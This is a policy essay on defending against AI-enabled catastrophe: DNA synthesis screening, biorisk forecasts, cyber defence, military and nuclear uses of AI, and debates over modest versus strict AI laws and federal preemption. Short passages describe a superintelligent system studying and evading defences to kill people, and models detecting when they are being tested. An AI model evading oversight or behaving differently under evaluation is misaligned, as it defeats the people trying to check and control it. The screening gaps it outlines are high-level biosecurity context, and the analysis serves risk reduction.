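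The case for resilience starts with the weakness of the safeguards inside AI models, which *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes as neither compulsory nor failsafe. If a dangerous model is likely to reach someone who would misuse it eventually, there is reason to prepare defences beforehand.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) calls societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Nobody has the spending figures to settle this, but the claim is plausible. Voters seldom thank a government for preventing an epidemic, and the benefits are spread over people who don't know they were in danger. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also describes governments as reluctant to invest in resilience, which it prefers to restrictions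 on what companies may release. A country could invest in resilience and restrict releases too.

### How DNA synthesis screening works

To make a virus from scratch, a person needs its genetic sequence, the DNA itself and the skill to turn that DNA into a working virus. The sequences of many dangerous viruses are public, and AI may supply some of the skill. Most laboratories buy their DNA from specialist companies, so a good time to stop an attacker is when they order it. In 2017 Canadian scientists showed that building a virus this way was a practical concern by rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA.

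A company that screens its orders uses software to compare the requested DNA with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and has staff check the customer. American guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, asks companies to verify that everyone who will receive such a sequence has a legitimate reason for it, and to keep records of each transfer. A vaccine laboratory that orders part of an influenza virus should pass after a few questions, while a private individual with no laboratory should be refused.

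Many DNA suppliers already screen orders voluntarily, but the screening has worked poorly. In a test that Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran with the FBI's approval, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed around 50 million people. Attackers can also spread small orders over several companies so that no company sees all of them.

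Screening software looks for DNA that resembles known threats. AI design tools have opened another gap because they can rewrite a toxin so that its DNA looks unfamiliar but the toxin may still work. Microsoft researchers reported this problem in *Science* in 2025. After they and the software makers patched the screening tools, about 3% of the designs most likely to work still got through. Google DeepMind has built a prototype that hides a watermark in AI-designed proteins, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A watermark could help a supplier recognise a design from a cooperative developer's tool, but an attacker would presumably use a tool that doesn't add one.

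Some laboratories no longer need to order DNA because they can print it with a benchtop synthesiser. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that scientists can also alter a pathogen's DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, and screening would not catch these changes.

### Screening rules in the United States, Britain and the EU

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes screening of synthetic DNA orders, previously voluntary, a condition of federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal funding for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records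 for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and send test orders to see whether suppliers catch them. New benchtop synthesisers must block any job that an approved screening program has not cleared, except for limited offline use.

Under the policy, one researcher's violation can count against their whole university, which could immediately lose its funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, so it qualifies as a near-term option.

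Its main weakness is that it leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and terrorists are unlikely to have federal funding. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and other customers may decide to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes, but nothing requires them to. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026) reported further doubts among American scientists. Esvelt thinks people could evade the 50-nucleotide cut-off by using shorter pieces. Gronvall worries about the many benchtop machines already in use, since the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change real progress but questioned whether NIST would get the money to do so much work in so little time.

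| Place | Whom the rules cover | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal policy | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and their suppliers | In force in stages until October 2027 |
| United States, bills in Congress | All suppliers that sell to American customers | Pending in both chambers |
| European Union, Biotech Act | Sellers of certain high-risk products and benchtop synthesisers | Proposal; health ministers first debated it in June 2026 |
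| United Kingdom | Nobody is bound | Voluntary guidance since 2024; ministers are considering a law |

In Congress, a bipartisan bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would make screening compulsory for every company that sells to American customers, and would add audits and test orders (AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*). The industry largely wants this. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an executive at a DNA supplier complained that companies that don't screen face no real consequences. Those companies save money and can undercut the ones that do. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for compulsory screening in June 2026, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*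 (2026). It was easy for them to sign because the rules would apply to another industry, but the DNA manufacturers signed it too.

NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to pass a combined bill in early 2027 and the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year of that. On this timetable, the rules would be issued in 2028.

Europe is moving more slowly. The European Commission's Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would impose screening and reporting duties and create an advisory group to watch for new risks, including AI models used in biology (White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*). National health ministers held only a first policy debate the following June (Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*). British ministers are considering amending existing law to make screening compulsory, according to The Star's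 *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

An attacker can order synthetic DNA or RNA from whichever country has the weakest rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American screening rules could still spread abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep their American customers. That would work less well for a small supplier that sells only at home.

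*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets a target for 2030 of more than 80% of suppliers screening, with 90% able to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and each caught nine dangerous orders in ten, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would still succeed 28% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). Reporting refused orders matters about as much as refusing them, because the other 72% of attempts would raise an alarm and the police might find the attacker before a second try.

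### What forecasters expect from AI and from safeguards

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to quantify this danger. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates for scenarios with more capable AI and with stronger safeguards.

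The figures below are the experts' medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The study counts only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, so multiplying 100,000 by the probability gives a minimum for expected deaths. The last column instead assumes 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. That figure follows from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which equates a rise in yearly risk from 0.15% to 1.0% with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year (12,000 ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million).

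| Situation in 2028 | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year, minimum | Expected deaths a year, larger epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 300 | 4,200 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% | 1,500 | 21,000 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 | 17,500 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 400 | 5,600 |

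The benefit of safeguards should be measured as a fall from 1.25% to 0.4%. The often-quoted fall from 1.5% to 0.4% compares figures from different scenarios. Using the 1.25% figure, safeguards would save between 850 and 11,900 lives a year, worth roughly $8.5 billion to $119 billion at $10 million per life. The experts' package included legally required DNA screening in the major economies, protection against users who trick models into helping them, and a rule that developers must keep the weights of frontier models private. No major economy has adopted the rule on weights, and Chinese companies publish the weights of very capable models. DNA screening alone would presumably save fewer lives than the full package.

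The estimates have other weaknesses. The experts saw more danger in a model that does well on a virology test than in one that lets half of all non-experts make influenza, although the second sounds much worse. The difference may be noise in a small sample. The experts also expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecast would put the world in the 1.5% row today.

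A later experiment suggests that this would be too pessimistic. In 2025 the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the others also had AI models, some without their biological safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group completed all three core tasks. Although the models could answer written questions, they evidently did not help novices much with practical work. After seeing the result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

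That result is reassuring about AI from summer 2025, but much less so about AI from December 2026. The trial was also small, with about five people succeeding in one group and four in the other, so it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. If a repeat found that AI raised success from 5% to 25%, the forecasters would put the yearly risk at 0.7%.

In the original survey for the trial, the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. "Human-caused" also includes laboratory accidents, which may account for much of the baseline and which AI won't necessarily affect. The expected deaths in the table are therefore useful for judging whether screening deserves a few hundred million dollars, which it does on almost any of these numbers, but not for judging whether AI has already doubled the risk.

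### Early detection and protective equipment

If screening fails, the number of deaths depends on how early someone notices the outbreak. Infections that double every three days grow 32-fold in 15 days, so finding the outbreak that much sooner could mean tracing 100 infected people instead of 3,200.

Ordinary laboratory tests look for known germs and can miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as fluid from a patient's lungs, so doctors can find a pathogen that nobody thought to look for. According to King's College London's *Britain's biological security strategy*, bedside metagenomics is spreading from a handful of NHS trusts (the bodies that run English hospitals) towards thirty. This could identify a new disease in its first patients, if they go to a hospital that uses it. Sequencing sewage or aircraft waste covers more people, but usually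 detects a disease only after many have caught it.

Knowing the pathogen's sequence also lets scientists start on a vaccine. Britain was the first country to approve a Covid-19 vaccine after a large trial, in December 2020, almost eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's sequence. Governments and drug companies have since adopted a goal of 100 days. Even that would be far too slow if infections doubled every three days, so people would need some physical protection in the meantime.

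Masks and clean air work against any airborne germ, however its designer altered it. A reusable rubber respirator with replaceable filters protects its wearer much better than a surgical mask and lasts for months. If each costs $30, the United States could buy one for each of its 50 million essential workers for $1.5 billion. At $10 million per life, saving 150 people in total would justify the purchase. The program would also have to train workers, make sure their respirators fit, and replace filters and worn rubber. But protecting these workers could keep power stations, farms and hospitals running during a very bad pandemic, and the failure of those services could kill more people than the virus.

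Respirators and better ventilation are the realistic choices for the next two years, because newer equipment will take longer. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) invited proposals for protective systems that don't rely on drugs, but the winners only need to produce a tested prototype. Discussing the American screening policy, Gronvall similarly argued that governments should put more into vaccines and hospital preparation, which also help in natural pandemics.

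Detection might also deter some attackers. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution, or tracing a pathogen to whoever released it, as a deterrent. Attribution might well deter a government that feared retaliation, but it would not deter a cult that wanted to end the world.

### Cyberattacks and early access for defenders

Cyberattacks kill mainly by stopping services that keep people alive. In 2024 criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, and a hospital trust later confirmed that the resulting delay in testing had contributed to a patient's death. An attack that shut down electricity or water across a region for weeks could kill thousands.

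Since attackers and defenders can use the same AI model to find software flaws, defenders gain an advantage if they get the model first. They search their own code, fix the flaws they find and send the fixes to customers, who install them before attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos followed this approach, and the June executive order also provides for early access by trusted partners. The head start probably lasts months at most, since the best open-weight models are only months behind.

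Defenders can now permanently fix some kinds of software flaw. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it found. Such proofs used to take experts years, and verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. But each proof covers only the property it states. For example, one shows that certain programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size, but it doesn't protect against an employee giving away a password.

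Attackers benefit from the same progress. In September 2026 two engineers using AI coding agents broke the public record for factoring RSA numbers, the large numbers that protect much encrypted traffic. One of them, Stephen Weis of Anthropic, said many organisations with large numbers of graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. American standards have required longer keys for more than a decade, but old equipment may still use the short ones.

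Installing the fix for a software flaw often takes longer than finding the flaw. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, even though Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier. If hospitals installed half of their missing fixes every 30 days, a 60-day head start would still leave a quarter of the vulnerable machines unprotected. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Governments should therefore direct money and staff to the systems whose failure would kill people soonest, such as hospitals, water plants and the power grid. Machines too old to repair need to come off the internet.

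Operators also need a way to work without computers. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours. The outage would have lasted longer if the utilities had got rid of their manual switches or the people who knew how to use them.

Most countries could do all of this without new laws, but it costs money that hospitals would rather spend on patients. A government could pay for it directly, or allow software companies early access to a strong model only if they support their public-service customers first.

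### Three military uses of AI

Armed forces use AI in ways that leave people with very different amounts of control:

| Use | What the software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Combines intelligence and proposes targets | Whether to strike each target |
| Target selection | Finds and attacks targets after launch | Where and when to release the weapon |
| Nuclear command | Could help detect an attack or recommend a response | Whether to use nuclear weapons |

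An advisory system can still cause many deaths if officers approve its proposals without checking them. The United States and Israel began a war on Iran on 28 February 2026, and Maven, an AI system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If a team needed half an hour to check each target, about 21 teams would have had to work without a break to check them all.

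One strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

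The deaths and Maven's use in the campaign are established, but it is unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether Claude analysed any information about it, or whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. People also make such errors without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers relied on outdated maps. If AI contributed to the mistake at Minab, it may have done so mainly by producing targets faster than anyone could check them.

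Governments could respond to that risk without waiting for the findings by requiring a recent image of every target, a check by someone who has not seen the software's recommendation, and a record that investigators can examine later. These rules would slow attacks somewhat, so commanders will resist them in a war against an opponent with no such rules.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some drones already do this for the last part of their flight, after jamming cuts their link to the operator. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has long warned that such weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. A small group could release thousands of autonomous drones at once, without needing a soldier to aim at each victim.

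A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban any type. No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. The main international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Governments asked an expert group to draft the elements of an agreement before a review conference in late 2026, but the group works by consensus, so one country can block the draft.

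The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, has shown broad support for rules on automated weapons. In a November 2025 committee vote, 156 countries backed a resolution on them and five opposed it, including the United States and Russia. The armed forces of these two countries matter far more to the outcome than those of most supporters. A treaty without them might still discourage exports and make these weapons less acceptable, as the 1997 landmine ban did.

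### Nuclear launch decisions

The strongest commitments to human control concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent described a broader understanding with China on military AI, which would add to the 2024 statement. None of these statements provides for inspections, and the two with China don't bind Russia.

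The joint statement of 2024 also covers only the decision itself. A president who has perhaps ten minutes to respond to a missile warning depends on what the warning system reports. In November 1979 American computers showed a massive Soviet attack because a training exercise had got into the live system, and officers discovered the error by checking with radars and satellites. AI could give leaders a few more minutes by analysing radar and satellite data faster. But developers have no data from a real nuclear attack and must train it on simulations, so it could give wrong answers with high confidence.

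The United States and China could extend their promise to nuclear warning systems. Each could require any warning of an attack to be confirmed by a sensor whose data had not passed through the same AI, and tell the other that it had done so. Either could make this change alone without weakening its ability to retaliate. The change would reduce the danger of an accidental nuclear war, which could kill hundreds of millions of people, but it would not prevent leaders from starting one on purpose.

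### Extinction scenarios that these defences would not stop

Resilience works best against small attacks by people with limited skill. A panel surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 12%, even with pragmatic measures in place.

A superintelligent system that aimed to kill people, or to remove them as obstacles, could study the defences and find ways around them. DNA screening would not stop a system that controlled its own laboratory, and a system that found new software flaws faster than people could repair them could get past patches. These measures also would not help if governments and companies willingly gave such a system control of their factories, weapons and power grids, because it would already have the access the defences were meant to prevent.

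Some biological attacks could defeat these defences. A virus that spread for years before causing symptoms might infect most people before anyone put on a mask, unless metagenomic sequencing happened to find it. Several different pathogens released in many cities at once could exhaust hospitals and vaccine factories. In 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, artificial organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to recognise them, and respirators can't protect crops. The scientists thought making such bacteria was at least a decade away, although AI could shorten that.

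In these cases the only reliable protection is to prevent anyone from building the dangerous system or organism. Stored food, working power stations and protected staff could still help any survivors of an attack recover.

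## Whether modest rules help or hinder stronger ones

People who agree that AI could kill everyone still disagree about which laws to ask for. Some want whatever can pass now, such as reporting requirements and audits, because a stricter law may never pass. Others would hold out for compulsory licences or a ban. They fear that a weak law would use up the little time Congress has for AI, override stronger state laws and persuade voters that Congress has dealt with the problem.

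A weak law's effect on later laws can matter more than the good it does directly. Suppose a reporting law would remove 1% of the extinction risk, while a strict licensing law would remove 30% but has only a 20% chance of passing in the next five years. Waiting for the strict law removes 6% of the risk on average (20% × 30%). Passing the reporting law in the meantime raises the average to 6.8% if the strict law's chances stay the same. If they fall to 15%, the average drops to about 5.4%, and if they rise to 25%, it increases to about 8.3%. In this invented example, a change of a few percentage points in the strict law's chances outweighs the reporting law's direct effect.

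### How modest rules could lower the risk

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 was a weak American law that saved lives. It mainly required honest labels, and a company could sell a new medicine without testing it. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. More than 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration had no power to seize a drug for being unsafe, but it could seize this one for its false label, because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one didn't. Officials recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons the company had made. If the recovered gallons had been as deadly as the six that patients drank, they could have killed about 4,000 people.

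The label rule worked only because the government already had inspectors who could track down the bottles. A strict AI law would also depend on staff, and the Institute for Security and Technology makes the same point about CAISI's testing. A modest law that pays for such staff now would make a later licensing law more useful.

Such institutions last longer if Congress creates them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 blog post, compares two investigative bodies. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, is established by statute and has survived for almost sixty years. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 to investigate hacking, was based only on an executive order. Its 2024 report on a break-in at Microsoft identified specific failures and led to changes, but the administration dissolved the board in January 2025, during another investigation.

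Modest rules can also bring out information that prevents the next accident. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. The government then created a confidential channel for reporting near misses, which gives pilots who use it some protection from punishment. AI developers had no equivalent duty to warn one another when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May 2026.

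The evidence that weak laws lead to strong ones is much thinner. Congress did pass a stricter drug law in 1938, but the bill had been stuck for five years until the elixir deaths. Psychologists have studied a similar idea, the foot-in-the-door effect. In a 1966 experiment, 76% of Californian homeowners who had agreed to display a small sign about safe driving later accepted a huge, ugly one on their lawn, compared with 17% of those not asked before. But a 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues found that nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite one. Legislators also face lobbyists and elections, so results from homeowners may not apply to them.

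State AI laws are somewhat better evidence. New York and Illinois borrowed much of California's law, and Illinois added audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks, despite the federal government's hostility to state rules. California's law may have made the later ones easier to pass, or all three states may have been responding to the same worries and would have acted anyway.

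### How modest rules could raise the risk

Congress has very little time for AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require an AI "kill switch" that companies would control themselves. He considered this the only idea that could pass soon (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). The bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran would go much further by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. If Kennedy's version became law, many members of Congress might consider the matter settled.

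The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 may have delayed stronger regulation of industrial chemicals by reducing the pressure for it. The Act left tens of thousands of existing chemicals on the market without requiring tests. In 1991 a federal court overturned most of a ban on asbestos because regulators had not met the Act's heavy burden of proof, and Congress did not seriously revise the law until 2016. Without the Act, however, Congress might have passed nothing.

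Modest bills don't always compete with stronger ones. A group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence can endorse a state reporting law with just a press release, without setting back its work on the ban. The two compete more when the group's staff must spend a year on the reporting law, or when both proposals need the same committee's support.

A weak rule can also give false comfort, particularly after technology has outgrown it. In 1912, British law set the number of lifeboats by a ship's size, but the scale stopped at 10,000 tons, and the Titanic was more than four times that size. It carried more lifeboats than the law required, yet they had room for only about half of the 2,200 people on board, and some 1,500 died. An AI developer that publishes a safety framework and passes an audit can likewise say truthfully that it does everything the law requires. A compute threshold written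 in 2023 is as likely to become outdated as the lifeboat scale was.

### Preemption from June to December 2026

A weak federal law does the clearest harm when it overrides stronger laws, as happened with cigarettes. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission decided to require packets and advertisements to warn that smoking could cause death from cancer. The next year Congress required a milder warning on packets, that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". It forbade anyone to require a different warning on packets or, for several years, any warning in advertisements. Tobacco companies later used federal labelling law to defeat some lawsuits by smokers. The FDA did not get broad power over cigarettes until 2009.

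Supporters of federal preemption want to spare AI companies a patchwork of state rules, as the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Fifty different testing regimes would waste engineers' time, but so far the states have largely copied one another, and the main duties in their laws fall on large companies that can afford the lawyers.

Earlier attempts to stop state AI laws had offered little in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that would withhold federal funds from states with certain AI laws. The White House called for preemption again in 2026, according to *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump’s State AI Law Moratorium*, in which Senator Chris Murphy's office announced a bill to repeal the order.

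The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, would have paired federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Representative Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

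Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to loss of control but set a standard that it did not meet: "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts."

In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have blocked state rules on only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still have protected children, enforced general laws and decided which AI systems their own agencies buy. The consumer group Public Knowledge supported it, according to Capitol Releases.

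The July bill was also worse for the states because its preemption section had no expiry date. The section would have taken effect immediately, while large developers would have had a year to publish the frameworks required by federal law. If courts had read the section as its sponsors did, California could have lost the power to enforce its own framework rule up to a year before the federal one began. The new under secretary could also have raised the compute threshold but not lowered it. As training became more efficient, dangerous models could have fallen below the federal threshold while states were barred from filling the gap.

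*Congress moves at tech pace* also warned that companies might persuade a court that compulsory disclosure violates their freedom of speech. The bill did not say that preemption would end if the federal duties did, so states could have been barred from acting even with no federal rule in force. A single sentence making preemption depend on those duties would have solved the problem.

The July bill would also have restricted federal officials, which shows that a law can add one power while removing another that already works. It would have given the Commerce Secretary a new emergency power to suspend a model, but made this the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. To repeat the June 2026 export-control action on those grounds, officials would have had to use the new procedure.

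By September no AI bill had enough support to pass. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed letting a weak federal standard preempt state laws, and Trahan said her bill should "just be the start", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for binding safety standards that the government sets and enforces, compulsory independent audits, and a federal floor that states can exceed. They called these the minimum they would expect from a federal law. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

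The letter also drew signatories from both sides of the dispute over modest rules, who evidently agree that a law should not prevent a stronger one. Public Knowledge signed it after backing the July bill. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project signed too, although their organisations want to halt or pause frontier development.

None of the three main bills under consideration in early December would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The letter may have contributed, but so may the summer's incidents and the Democrats' midterm victory. The shift could reverse, because only one of the bills has a Republican sponsor, and preemption is an obvious concession to offer for more Republican votes and the president's signature.

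As a compromise, Congress could let states choose between a federal AI standard and one stricter alternative, the way it does for car pollution. Since 1967 federal law has generally barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but has let California apply for permission to set stricter ones. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards. Manufacturers therefore deal with at most two sets of rules, and AI developers could get similar certainty.

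### What experts preferred

Surveys of experts show broad support for modest measures. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues asked 92 people at AI companies, universities and non-profits what leading AI laboratories should do, and 51 replied. On average, they agreed with all 50 practices listed, and about 98% supported risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits. But the questions were about what companies should do, and someone who wants every company to hire an auditor may still oppose a law requiring it.

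Räuker and Aird sampled a narrower group for their *Survey on Intermediate Goals in AI Governance*, also published in 2023. They asked 229 people to rate possible goals for the field, and 107 replied. They chose people they believed knew about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, which gives great weight to the distant future. The answers help show what people already worried about extinction wanted to work on, but are weak evidence of what experts in general think. Both surveys predate every law and bill discussed here except the EU's AI Act.

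Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues came closer to ranking policies in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, published in December 2024. They asked 76 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination to judge 27 measures. The three that stood out were incident reports and the sharing of security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of the experts considered each of these effective in every area of risk.

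Saeri and colleagues questioned a more recent panel in late 2025, but it judged a package of moderate measures as a whole and expected the most serious risks to remain. Together, the surveys suggest that experts like modest measures but don't think they are enough. Neither Schuett's group nor Uuk's asked whether passing the popular measures first would make stricter ones more likely, so their surveys cannot settle the dispute.

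### "Radical Optionality"

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. This would keep governments from choosing between weak and strict rules too early. Winter and Bullock assume that AI could transform society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did, that nobody can predict its dangers in detail, that some government oversight is inevitable, and that competent institutions take years to build.

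The measures they list include incident reports, audits, whistleblower protection, government testing, and better pay and hiring rules for technical staff. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Bullock (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times as much funding as its American counterpart. He also lists avoiding premature and overly broad preemption as a way to keep options open.

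Winter and Bullock distrust detailed rules because legislators are bad at predicting technology. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated digital recorders, but it soon became mostly obsolete because people began copying music on personal computers. The $100 million cost threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have had the same problem. Months after the legislature passed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on an earlier model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the threshold faster than the legislature could pass a new bill.

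The main objection is that an option is useless to a government that uses it too late. One sympathetic reader of Bullock's summary observed that deciding when to act is the harder problem. The danger may never become obvious, since models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and companies will always be able to argue for waiting a few more months for evidence. Winter and Bullock's own point about slow institutions also applies to restrictions. A licensing office needs standards, trained staff and court-tested procedures, and it can't develop all of them before it starts issuing licences.

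Their partial answer is to write rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. Congress could decide now, for example, that developers need approval for new models once AI can do a set share of AI research without human help. A future Congress would then not have to act in a crisis. But companies would have a reason to keep the measured share just below the trigger, and a badly chosen trigger could fail in the same way as SB 1047's cost threshold.

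Libertarians have the opposite worry, that officials will misuse powers meant only for emergencies. Bullock admits he cannot promise they won't. The risk grew in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. A new AI agency would probably have little protection from political pressure, even with an expert staff.

### The main options compared

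The dates below assume that a government acts at the start of 2027. "Reversibility" means how easily the government could undo the measure and its effects.

| Option | Route to mass death | Time to effect | Need for other countries | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports | Misuse, loss of control | 3 to 12 months | Low | High |
| Outside tests and audits | Misuse, loss of control | 12 to 18 months | Low | High |
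| Emergency power to stop a model | Misuse, loss of control | Almost immediate | Low for domestic models; high for foreign ones | High, if orders expire |
| Approval before release | Misuse, loss of control | 18 months or more | High for open-weight models | Medium; a delayed model can come out later |
| Liability and insurance | Mainly loss of control | Immediate for incentives; years for court cases | Low | Medium; insurers and courts adapt slowly |
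| Limits on the speed of AI research | Mainly loss of control | 3 to 18 months | High if they last longer than the national lead | Medium; progress may jump afterwards |
| National ban on superintelligence | Loss of control | A year or more | Very high | Medium; a lost lead may be hard to regain |
| Chip export controls and location checks | Misuse by states; helps with loss of control | About a year | Medium; allies make key equipment | Low; China's own chip industry would remain |
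| Chip registers and cloud customer checks | Misuse, loss of control | 1 to 2 years | Medium | High |
| Verified treaty on training | Loss of control | Probably more than 2 years | Very high | Low; leaving could restart the race |
| DNA synthesis screening | Biological misuse | 10 months for federally funded laboratories; longer for others | Medium | High |
| Respirators, disease detection and software repairs | Misuse; some help with loss of control | Up to 2 years | Low | High; the equipment stays useful |
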